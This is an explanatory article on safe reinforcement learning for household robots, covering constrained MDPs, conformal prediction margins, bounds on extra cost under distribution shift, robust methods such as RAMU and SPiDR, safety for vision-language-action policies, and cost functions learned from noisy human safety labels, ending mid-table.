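# Safe robot reinforcement learning under distribution shift and noisy human input

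## What does a safety guarantee for a robot that learns from people promise?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and looks for behaviour that earns reward while keeping the cost within a limit. People can take part at every point by marking behaviour as dangerous, pushing an arm aside, taking over the controls, giving orders, or standing in the way. A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement about how the robot will behave, given assumptions about its surroundings and these people.

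Suppose a household robot, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads the dishwasher and carries plates and knives to the cupboards while somebody cooks. At each time step t, the robot is in a state sₜ, which covers its joints, the dishes and the people nearby, and it takes an action aₜ. Its policy π is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network. The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) might be one point for every dish in its right place. The cost c(sₜ, aₜ) might be 1 at any time step when the arm presses on a person, and 0 otherwise.

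The standard model that ties these together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give its most common form for an episode of fixed length, which for the kitchen robot is one unloading:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The cost budget d is the largest expected total cost the policy is allowed. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less (reward and cost may each have their own). E is the average over all random outcomes, including how the kitchen and the cook respond to the robot. The robot has to learn because it does not know these responses in advance, and they are specific to one kitchen and the people in it.

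The model is popular partly because it is convenient. Reward and cost are sums of the same kind, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and optimise the difference with ordinary tools.

### Three promises under one name

The CMDP limits average cost, so it treats frequent brief contact and rare prolonged contact the same if their averages are equal. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per unloading, ignoring discounting. Robot A brushes against somebody for a single time step in ten out of every hundred unloadings. Robot B touches nobody in ninety-nine unloadings, but in the hundredth it pins a hand against the counter for ten time steps. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so both meet the budget, and robot B doesn't violate the guarantee when it pins the hand.

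*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety into three levels. Methods at the lowest level only encourage the robot to respect its constraints, through simple penalties or a limit on expected cost. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most safe reinforcement learning research uses soft constraints of this kind, whose main attraction is that they don't require a model of the robot or its environment. The robot instead learns what is dangerous from experience, so it has to encounter some danger while learning.

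A stronger promise limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole episode:

P( sₜ is unsafe at some step t ) ≤ δ

With δ at 5 percent, robot B passes because only one in a hundred of its unloadings goes badly, and robot A fails because ten do. A probability limit counts bad episodes but doesn't measure how bad they are, so robot B can pass even though its bad unloading caught a person's hand under the arm. The number of bad episodes also depends on how often the robot works. At δ = 1 percent, a family that runs the dishwasher daily could have three or four bad unloadings a year.

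The probability in a safety guarantee is easy to misread. Brunke and colleagues state it for each time step, whereas Wachi and colleagues state it for the whole episode. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9 percent at each step and failures are independent, it will have at least one violation in 39 percent of its 500-step episodes.

The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 on that number guarantees a probability limit of 1 percent. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the budget. Robot B has a violation probability of exactly 1 percent but an expected count ten times as high, so it satisfies the limit and exceeds the budget. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that CMDP methods struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching unsafe states because they control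 that probability only indirectly, through the expected count.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much protection a discounted budget loses. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, an intended limit of 1 percent becomes a limit of about 30 percent. The worst case is a policy whose collisions all come in the last step, where discounting gives them almost no weight. Tightening the budget fixes this but makes the robot more cautious.

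Mestres and colleagues' algorithm estimates reward and cost from batches of trial runs. It then chooses the policy change that stays closest to pure reward-seeking while pushing the estimated violation back towards the limit. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a margin that depends on how biased the estimates are and how many trial runs go into them. In simulation, they trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within posture limits and a small drone to dodge moving obstacles, then ran policies on the real machines without further training. The method produced far fewer simulated episodes with a violation than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received no constraint. On the drone task, PPO did receive penalties for coming too close to obstacles. On squatting, PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, though finding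 that penalty took trial and error.

The robots behaved well in the paper's experiments, but the theorem is not yet a reason to expect that they would. The experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the required number of trial runs, which grows with the number of parameters in the network. A constraint written directly as a probability also tended to stall the learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse, so the experiments used a cumulative cost instead.

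The strongest promise is that no step ever violates the limit:

P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 at every step t

where ξ is the harm allowed in a single step, which for the kitchen robot would be zero. No budget is left for accidents, so the whole weight falls on the model under which somebody proved the statement. Suppose that model assumes that a hand never moves faster than 2 metres per second and that the arm stops within 0.3 seconds. An arm that brakes whenever a hand comes within 60 centimetres, plus its own braking distance, will then never strike a hand while moving. A child who lunges at 3 metres per second covers 90 centimetres in the same time. The proof is still correct and the child may still get hurt.

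*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves such hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic. They need accurate models and reduce performance. For example, a robot that keeps a large distance from everyone may be unable to get past the cook. Soft constraints suit simulation, or limits that are preferences. The review recommends combining the two, with soft constraints during training and a hard safety filter during use. The filter is a separate component that checks each action before the robot executes it. It has its own model of people, which includes an assumed maximum hand speed.

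### Where people enter

The question of whether such promises hold when people make mistakes originated in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023), a perspective article that offers a framework but no experiments. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues observed that most safe robot learning involved no human, and that where a human teacher did appear, information flowed only from teacher to robot. They proposed to build on interactive behaviours, in which robot and human influence and inform each other. For example, a robot in a public space plans a path around pedestrians and signals to them to move aside, while the pedestrians plan around the robot and signal back.

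The first of the framework's three stages is safe exploration, when the robot is new to its surroundings. A robot that learns purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one, so the kitchen robot needs somebody beside it to stop its arm from sweeping a knife off the counter. Constant supervision takes too much human labour to be practical for complex tasks, and Gu and colleagues hope to reduce that labour by letting the robot ask questions and explain itself.

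In the next stage, safety value alignment, the robot learns what the people around it consider safe. It can detect a collision with its sensors, but it needs human signals to learn that carrying a knife behind a child's back is unacceptable even when nothing happens. According to the article, current methods assume that the people giving these signals understand the dangers. In the last stage, safe collaboration, the robot and a person work towards a shared goal, such as handing over a hot dish. The evidence for this stage was thin. The article cites a packaging robot that nobody had tried in the real world or with people outside its training group.

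Gu and colleagues also distinguish four types of environment. A trusted environment is known and stable, an unstable one is known but changes, an uncertain one is only partly known, and an unknown one is one the robot has no information about. A bare counter with the dishes always in the same rack is close to trusted, while a new customer's kitchen on delivery day is unknown. They think safety is achievable in trusted environments and hard to achieve in the other three.

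Robustness to erroneous human behavior is first on their list of open challenges. They write that existing methods often neglect that people may give incorrect safety signals, and that people with different values may give conflicting ones. They distinguish honest mistakes from malicious input, which is meant to mislead the training.

The framework gives no formula for any stage, so "safe" could mean a budget, a probability limit or a hard guarantee. It also grades environments by what the robot knows about them and treats human error separately. But in a CMDP the cook is part of the environment, so even a fully mapped kitchen is no longer a trusted environment once somebody walks in.

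Different kinds of human input affect different parts of the model. A safety label, a human judgement that a state or a stretch of behaviour is safe or unsafe, shapes the cost. If the robot learns an estimated cost ĉ from labels, the budget limits ĉ but not the real harm c, which can include anything the labels missed. A correction, a change that a person makes to the robot's motion or plan, usually shapes the reward. During a takeover, a person controls the robot in place of its policy, so the data include both the person's actions and the policy's. An instruction selects the task. A person's physical presence affects how the world responds to each action.

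| Channel | In the kitchen | What a guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety label | A parent marks video clips of the arm as fine or dangerous | The parent recognises danger and reports it correctly, and other labellers would agree |
| Correction | Somebody pushes the arm away from the stove | The push reflects what the person wants, give or take a small error |
| Takeover | Somebody steers the arm by remote control as it nears a glass | The person steps in before the harm and steers better than the policy |
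| Instruction | "Put the sharp ones up high" | The words have one reading, fit the scene and resemble the training instructions |
| Physical presence | The cook reaches across the arm for the salt | People move as they did when engineers collected the data, whatever the robot does |

These assumptions are plausible, but all of them fail in everyday use. The rules that matter most are often the hardest to convey through labels. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that people find it hard to convey constraints that are conditional or seldom apply, such as "never carry a knife point-first past a child". Labellers' standards also shift. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's feedback changed with the robot's current policy.

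Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, doubts that several channels together would be safer than one, even though an error in the labels need not coincide with an error in a takeover. People adapt to the robot, which undermines both the demonstrations it learned from and the data behind its safety margins. In a system that combines the two, both could become unreliable in the same session. Yu presents this as a prediction that, to Yu's knowledge, nobody has tested. A test would log both kinds of error while a user gets used to the robot and check whether they rise together.

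The instruction channel has changed most in recent years. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the change to RT-2, the first vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A VLA policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers start with a model that has learned from internet data to connect images and text, then train it further on robot data. The policy is written π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where Iₜ are the images, ℓₜ is the instruction, qₜ is the robot's joint positions, and Aₜ is usually a short sequence of future actions. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the best can clean homes that were not in their training data.

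These policies also take other kinds of input. Kadam and Parsa describe a system called Hi Robot that accepts corrections from the user while it works. A training method called RECAP learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers. On its hardest tasks, it more than doubled the work done and roughly halved the failures, but those figures do not count harm. The usual way to adapt a VLA policy to a new robot, by imitating examples, has no cost budget. The survey also reviews evidence that some VLA policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

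### A safety margin from past errors

The robot can predict what the cook will do next, even though nobody can write down an equation for it. Engineers can then record how wrong the predictions were, and conformal prediction uses these errors to set a safety margin that holds with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the short procedure.

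Choose a score that is large when the prediction is bad. For the kitchen robot, let it be the distance between where the policy expected the cook's hand to be half a second later and where the hand actually was. Collect N such scores on fresh data, which played no part in training the predictor, and sort them from smallest to largest. Choose the error rate ε to tolerate. Then compute the rank

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

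where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

Suppose there are nine recordings, with errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 19 centimetres, and ε is 20 percent. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 11 centimetres. The robot stays out of a circle of that radius around the hand's predicted position. The coverage, meaning the probability that the hand is inside the circle, is at least 80 percent.

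The guarantee follows from where the tenth, future error falls when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. If they all come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It stays within the eighth smallest old error exactly when it takes one of the first eight places, and the chance of that is 8 in 10. This holds even if the predictor is bad, but larger errors make the circle grow, possibly until the robot can no longer reach the cupboard.

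A high-confidence guarantee needs many recordings. With nine recordings and ε = 5 percent, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the minimum for a finite threshold as N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε, which means 19 recordings for 95 percent coverage and 999 for 99.9 percent.

Lindemann and colleagues also specify that the percentage is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the recording, rather than a figure for one robot with one set of recordings. Someone might collect nine errors on an afternoon when the cook is unusually calm, and the resulting circle will then be too small from that day on. Based on the distribution they cite, the true coverage of a circle based on nine recordings falls below 60 percent about 7 times in 100. With 999 recordings,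 it typically stays within one or two percentage points of the target.

The guarantee also applies to only one prediction, and the robot makes thousands. If each has a 1 percent chance of missing, adding up those chances leaves no guarantee after a hundred predictions. One remedy is to score each complete unloading by its largest error, so that the threshold covers all its steps together. This limits the probability of a miss anywhere in the unloading, but each data point takes far more work to collect because it requires recording a complete unloading. In a small simulation, Lindemann and colleagues scored the larger of two sensor errors in this way, aiming for 95 percent coverage. Over 500 repetitions, they measured coverage of 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration points.

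In that simulation, the program drew old and new data from the same source. The general condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new errors into any other order leaves their joint probability unchanged. This requires no particular distribution and no model of the cook, but tomorrow's evening must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, or coverage can fall below the target. Yu argues that a robot near people breaks the condition because each movement of its arm changes what the person does next. A cook who has learned that the arm always gives way reaches across it sooner and faster than in any of the nine recordings, but the circle stays 11 centimetres wide.

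## How much safety is lost when the world differs from training?

Like the 11-centimetre circle, a cost budget depends on its conditions. A policy's expected cost of 25 is an average over one particular world, usually a simulator, and the same policy will have a different average in a kitchen with a wet floor. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and the conditions of use. For some shifts, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the extra harm. For the rest, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately change the world and count what goes wrong.

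Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, sort shifts by where they enter the exchange between robot and world:

| Shift | In the kitchen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The floor is wet, or the plates are heavier than in training | The probabilities of the next state |
| Observation | A joint sensor reads two degrees too high | The information that the policy acts on |
| Action | A worn motor delivers less force than the policy commands | The action that reaches the arm |
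| Timing | The arm executes every command 80 milliseconds late | The moment at which a reading or command takes effect |
| Cost signal | The contact sensor misses light touches | The harm that training or evaluation counts |
| Scene | The tiles are new and the cupboard is on another wall | The camera images, and sometimes the dynamics and the cost as well |

The cook is part of the environment, so a cook who moves faster than those in the training data also causes a dynamics shift, whether the cook is always fast or speeds up in response to the robot.

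### How a small error becomes a large cost

A fixed policy can run in two worlds, the training model and the real kitchen. Let C be the largest possible cost of a single step, and let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards in the training model. V(s) lies between 0 and C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the same range for rewards between 0 and 1.

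The two worlds differ in how likely an action is to lead to each next state. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose that this distance between the two worlds' next-state distributions is at most t for every state and action. With t = 0.001, for example, the probability of any event that can follow an action differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between training and the kitchen.

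Now let the robot take one step in the real kitchen and continue in the training model from there. Only the distribution of the next state has changed. In the worst case, a share t of the probability has moved from the state with the lowest V to the state with the highest, so the expected future cost rises by at most t × C/(1 − γ). Then let the first two steps happen in the kitchen, then the first three, and so on until every step does. The k-th replacement adds at most γᵏ × t × C/(1 − γ), because its consequences start k steps later. Adding up γ + γ² + γ³ + … gives γ/(1 − γ), so in total

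extra cost ≤ γ t C / (1 − γ)²

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, build their own safety proof on an exact version of this sum, the telescoping lemma.

Suppose the kitchen robot's cost is 1 for each time step the arm spends within 20 centimetres of a person, and the budget is 25. With γ = 0.99, V can be at most 100. An error of t = 0.001 in one step therefore adds at most 0.1, and summing over all steps multiplies this by 99, so the extra cost is at most 9.9. A policy that exactly meets its budget in training could reach 34.9 in the kitchen, which is 40 percent over budget.

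The factor 1/(1 − γ), which Chi and colleagues call the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, here 100. It appears twice because a longer horizon means both more chances for something to go differently from training and more time for the consequences to last. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such difference is almost 10 percent, and its consequences can last for another 100 steps. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps, and the same t gives a bound of 999 out of a possible 1,000, which rules out almost nothing.

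The bound is a worst case, but some robots come close to it. For example, a robot that never incurs any cost in training might have a 0.1 percent chance at each step in the kitchen of wedging its arm against a chair and never getting free. Its expected discounted cost is 9.0, not far below the limit of 9.9. If the robot instead backs away after a single step, its expected cost is only about 0.1, even though the modelling error is the same size. The bound is much higher than this because it must assume that the robot can't recover, and that the error has its full size in every state and always increases the cost.

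The calculation suits some other kinds of shift better than others. A sensor fault that changes the robot's choice of action with probability 0.001 has a bound of 10 instead of 9.9. An error of at most 0.001 per step in the cost signal adds only 0.1, since it doesn't change how a given policy moves the robot. The error matters more if training steers the policy towards harm that isn't counted. A delay is harder to treat as a small error because the arm executes an outdated command at every step. This means t may be close to 1, in which case the bound rules out no amount of harm.

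Imitation learning has a similar problem. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) separates shift caused by the learner's own small deviations from shift caused by variations in the environment, and notes that both can propagate and grow over time. VLA policies mostly learn by imitation, so both kinds of shift are relevant to them.

### Meeting the budget in every plausible world

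Engineers can compensate by training with a smaller budget. If they are sure that t is no more than 0.001, a training budget of 15.1 will keep the real cost within 25. But this soon becomes impractical as t grows. Slightly above t = 0.0025, the correction uses up the whole budget, and even a policy with zero cost in training would not pass.

A robust CMDP is less crude. Engineers choose an uncertainty set U of models that might describe the real world, and the policy has to meet the budget in all of them:

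maximise over π: the lowest expected reward under any model in U

subject to: expected cost ≤ d under every model in U

This replaces the general-purpose bound with the worst cost that this particular policy can incur, which takes into account the robot's ability to recover from its mistakes. It can still lower reward, because adding a model to U can rule out policies but never allow new ones. Suppose the robot can put away ten dishes if it takes the short way past the cook, but only seven if it takes a detour. If U contains one model with a slippery floor on which the short way exceeds the cost budget, the robot takes the detour every evening, even when the floor is dry.

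Robust CMDPs are also hard to solve. As and colleagues point out that the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. For example, a weak motor might lose the most dishes while a slippery floor causes the most contact. An algorithm that follows the definition has to search for both worst models again whenever the policy changes.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) avoids that search with RAMU, a method that needs data from only one training environment. For each recorded step it learns from, the algorithm generates five alternative outcomes by stretching or shrinking each component of the movement by up to 20 percent. If the arm moved ten centimetres to the left, the alternatives lie between eight and twelve centimetres. The algorithm then estimates the future cost from each outcome and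 combines the estimates with unequal weights.

Those weights come from a risk measure, a rule that combines a range of outcomes into a single number and gives worse outcomes more weight. In the paper's main experiments, the worst of the five outcomes gets 46 percent of the weight and the best gets 6 percent, whereas a plain average would give each 20 percent. If the five estimated costs are 30, 24, 20, 18 and 13, their average is 21, but RAMU trains on a value of about 25. For reward, it gives the lowest estimate the most weight.

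Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to taking the worst case, in both the objective and the constraint, over a set of reweighted versions of the chosen distribution of models. The choice of distribution therefore matters a great deal, because if it gives no weight to wet floors, no reweighted version will either.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, in which a cart balances a pole or a two-legged or four-legged figure walks and runs. After training, they changed the physics and counted how often the policies still met their budget. Cost and reward are relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning:

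| Training method | Budget met | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Simulator that varies the parameter changed in the test | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Simulator that varies a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that takes over 5% of actions in training | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

The first row is the most worrying because the training algorithm was designed to respect a cost budget, yet its policies did so only about half the time in changed conditions. RAMU halved this baseline's cost without losing reward, because a policy that can't cope with changed physics also does its task badly. Training in a simulator with well-chosen randomisation earned somewhat more reward than RAMU but incurred more cost. Training with an adversary worked about as well as RAMU, but it provokes the worst actions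 during training, which would be reckless on a real robot near people.

The fourth row shows that preparing for one kind of change gave almost no protection against another. RAMU did well with a generic guess about the physics, but one in five of its policies still exceeded the budget. Queeney and Benosman limit their claims to shifts in dynamics and budgets on expected total cost, so the claims don't cover noisy sensors or hard limits.

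### A penalty for uncertain predictions

Many robotics teams train in simulators that vary friction, mass and similar parameters between episodes. This technique, domain randomisation, usually optimises the average over all the simulated worlds. Work by As and colleagues shows that a policy trained on this average can be unsafe even when every simulated world is close to the real one.

Their counterexample has two actions that can both lead to a state with reward and cost. In every simulated world, the first action gets there with probability 51 percent and the second with 50 percent. In reality, the figures are 52 and 51 percent. The budget corresponds to exactly 51 percent, so training picks the first action, which earns more and appears to just meet the limit but exceeds it in reality. Randomisation can't help, because all the simulators underestimate both probabilities. With γ = 0.99,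 though, the excess is only about 1 on a budget of about 50. The example proves that a violation can happen, but gives little indication of how bad violations are in practice.

Their method, SPiDR, starts from a bound like the one above but replaces total variation, which exaggerates small physical errors. If a simulator predicts that a cup will come to rest at one exact spot and the real cup stops a millimetre away, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the cup had fallen on the floor. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, so a millimetre counts as a millimetre. The real expected cost then exceeds the average simulated cost by at most

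γL/(1 − γ) × the average distance between simulated and real next states

where L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. L takes the place of the second horizon factor. It is large if a tiny displacement can decide between safety and harm, as it does for a cup at the edge of the counter.

The average in this bound covers the states that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can lower it by keeping to situations that the simulator models well. SPiDR makes the policy do that through the cost. At each step of training, it runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state and action and computes the variance v(s, a) of their predicted next states. The new cost is

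c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

where the weight λ sets the degree of caution. Any ordinary CMDP algorithm can then do the training. As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap requires, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it in the real world.

The SPiDR experiments tested policies trained purely in simulation on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. SPiDR stayed within its safety limits on both machines, while domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR's caution did little harm to performance, and it improved performance on the car because the domain-randomised policy often drove past its target. On the four-legged robot, RAMU with its default settings followed commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial. However,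 the samples were small, with five trials for each policy on the car and ten on the four-legged robot, and RAMU might have done better with other settings.

The method's weak point is that it infers error from variance, and simulators whose predictions agree can all be wrong. As and colleagues rule this out by assuming that reality is close to the mixture of simulated worlds and that the predictions have some minimum spread. Those assumptions are reasonable for the friction of a tyre. But a kitchen simulator that contains no cook will give nearly identical predictions for an arm sweeping across an empty counter, so the penalty will be near zero where the real cook stands. In one car task, where the training simulator left out some of the test simulator's physics, the method was the only one compared that met the limit, but none of the experiments had a person walk in front of the car.

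A policy may also make the opposite error and avoid safe places because the simulators' predictions about them are uncertain. The theorem does not limit how much reward is lost this way.

### Many shifts, many methods

Most papers on robust learning test a new method against the shift it was made for. Chen and colleagues put 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones into one library and tested them under common conditions, using 273 perturbation configurations in all. The largest comparison covers 20 of the methods and 220 configurations, on tasks such as walking, reaching, navigating a maze and driving. For this comparison, the team trained each method five times, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. The perturbations have four levels of severity. On the walking tasks, for example, gravity differs from normal by 10 percent in either direction at the mildest level and by 40 percent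 at the most severe.

Robust methods did better than standard ones at every level of shift, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the strongest, where a robot would need robustness most. The points measure task reward, not safety, on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and a good one roughly 100. The kind of shift a method was designed for was also a poor predictor of the kind it handled best.

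Changes in dynamics did the most damage in tests modelled on real robots, but the second most damaging shift depended on the task. For a hopping robot it was delay, which lowered the score by about two-thirds because a late command makes the robot fall. For an arm that pushes an object it was moving the goal, which lowered the score by about a quarter. Several shifts would ordinarily occur together in a real kitchen, and combining all of them in the tests did more damage than any one alone, bringing even the strongest methods below half of their normal score.

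Liu, Guo and colleagues studied safe reinforcement learning under perturbed observations as early as 2022. Four years later, the library's two robust safe methods, RAMU and SPiDR, both address changes in dynamics rather than in observations.

Chen and colleagues measured safety on a simulated arm that opens a drawer. The cost measures how far the arm strains its joints towards their limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. They tested the arm in conditions beyond the training ranges, such as more friction, a heavier cabinet or longer delays. Domain randomisation matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6 percent, but none of its episodes stayed within the budget, compared with 84 percent of SPiDR's.

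The two policies would have scored equally on a test that measured only success. Robustness doesn't fully explain the gap in safety, though. The settings listed for domain randomisation include no cost budget, so its training apparently included no incentive to protect the joints, whereas SPiDR was trained to keep cost within a limit of 20. A fairer comparison would be domain randomisation with the same budget and no penalty for uncertainty.

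Even with 84 percent of episodes within budget, a household robot that opened twenty drawers a day under such conditions would exceed its limit about three times a day. This doesn't contradict SPiDR's theorem, because the budget limits only the average, as it did for robots A and B. The harm here is wear on a joint, but few families would accept the same rate if the harm were pressure on someone's hand.

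### Safety limits for policies that follow instructions

The benchmark's last test uses a VLA policy, π₀.₅. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight conditions in simulation. They measured performance by how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration. The policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. The blur altered the images only about a seventh as much as a change in brightness that did almost no harm, so the amount of visual change is a poor measure of the danger. For this kind of robot, a greasy camera lens may be a bigger problem than a heavier battery. The test did not measure cost, so we don't know whether a policy with blurred vision stops, fumbles or hits something.

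In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the CMDP to VLA policies, which gives the policies the cost budget that imitation lacks. They express safety requirements as costs, provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and then use safe reinforcement learning to constrain the policy. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), sets out the objective with a separate budget for each safety cost, so that a policy can't offset more of one kind of harm with less of another.

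On tasks in which a mobile robot finds and handles objects, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58 percent less cumulative violation cost than the best earlier method, with task performance 3.85 percent higher. They also report that the safer behaviour carried over to perturbations that were absent from training, which suggests that the policy learned something more general than which places to avoid. But the training problem has no uncertainty set, so the result covers only the perturbations they tried and gives no bound on violations under other perturbations. About a sixth of the earlier method's violation cost also remains, and whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the earlier policy was.

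*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this approach, which penalises expected cost, often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains a second network, a safety critic, to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region where it can avoid failure. Training optimises only reward inside that region and teaches recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the method's cumulative safety cost was on average 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

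This directly addresses whether the robot could get out of trouble, which made the difference between an extra cost of 9.0 and one of 0.1. But the critic works from camera images, so blur that misleads the policy about the position of a battery can also mislead the critic about the distance to a hand. The critic also learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns by following a written rubric, which saves people from labelling costs by hand. If the scores miss a kind of harm, they don't train the critic to treat it as dangerous.

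## What happens when people label danger wrongly or disagree about it?

People can recognise dangers that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a knife carried behind a child's back. They also overlook dangers, flag harmless movements and disagree with one another. A robot that learns its cost function from people's safety labels learns these errors too, so it can do more harm than its budget allows even in a kitchen that matches the training conditions exactly.

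### How labels become a cost

Labelling each time step of a 500-step unloading separately would take 500 decisions. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) reduces this work by cutting each recording into segments. The labeller marks a segment as unsafe if anything dangerous happens in it, and every step gets the label of its segment. A neural network then learns to distinguish steps labelled unsafe from steps labelled safe. The learned cost of a step is 1 if such steps appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

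A dangerous step occurs only in unsafe segments, so it gets a cost of 1, but a harmless step can occur in both safe and unsafe segments. If the arm usually opens the cupboard just before it swings a knife round, opening the cupboard will appear mostly in unsafe segments and will also get a cost of 1. If the labels are all correct and there are enough of them, the only errors are overestimates like this one, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. A policy that stays within budget on the learned cost therefore stays within budget on the true cost.

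The method makes the agent cautious, which lowers its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tested it on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20. The method kept the cost down to 8.20 but earned a reward of only 5.78, compared with 23.50 for an algorithm that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues lost much less reward on a similar task (24.65 against 26.16), but they collected a label for every step and allowed a cost of 40. A script produced their labels from the true cost, so the experiment contained no human mistakes.

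People can also compare two recordings and pick the safer one. In the usual statistical model for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, the choice becomes more certain as the gap between the two estimated costs grows. The model is good at ranking but doesn't reliably recover the size of the costs. Pinning a hand ranks as less safe than brushing against a sleeve whether it is twice or ten times as harmful, but that difference affects whether a policy stays within a limit on expected cost. Li and colleagues found that the standard model underestimates rare, very costly runs. On the navigation task, a policy trained on its estimates had a true cost of 26.97, a third above the limit, although the method assumes error-free labels.

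The remedy is to add a margin during training, which pushes the estimated cost of every run labelled unsafe well past the threshold instead of just above it. This brought the true cost down to 18.50 with almost no loss of reward. The algorithm keeps adjusting the margin until the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. This works if the labels are right, but if people overlook a fifth of the unsafe runs, the adjustment lowers the predicted share to match.

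### What a missed danger does to the budget

Suppose labellers overlook a fraction m of the dangerous steps, at random, and never raise a false alarm. The measured cost is then on average 1 − m times the true cost, so a policy that exactly meets a measured budget d has a true expected cost of

d / (1 − m)

With a budget of 25 and m = 0.2, this is 31.25. With m = 0.5, it is 50.

False alarms have the opposite effect from misses, because they use up the budget on harmless steps. If labellers flag 2 percent of the harmless steps in a 500-step unloading, those flags add about 10 to the measured cost (ignoring discounting) and leave about 15 for real danger. At 5 percent, they fill the whole budget of 25 and leave no room for real danger. The two errors can also cancel. With 20 percent misses and 1 percent false alarms, the true cost comes to 25.3, very close to the budget, even though the robot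 has learned the wrong distinction between safe and dangerous steps.

More labels can correct for random errors if many people judge the same situation. A classifier that follows the majority will count a situation as dangerous even if one in five people labels it safe. With few labels, random errors still do damage, as a test in *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) shows. In this method, a labeller says only whether a run was still acceptable at its end or at a few checkpoints. The model calculates the probability that the run is still acceptable by multiplying one factor per step. A harmless step has a factor near 1, and a step that tends to lead to rejection has a much lower one. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so costs add up over a run and an ordinary CMDP algorithm can use them. If the estimates are right, a budget of 0.105, which is −ln 0.9, ensures that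 at least 90 percent of runs are acceptable.

Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random and trained on 1,000 labelled runs each time. The true cost was supposed to stay within 25:

| Simulated robot | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
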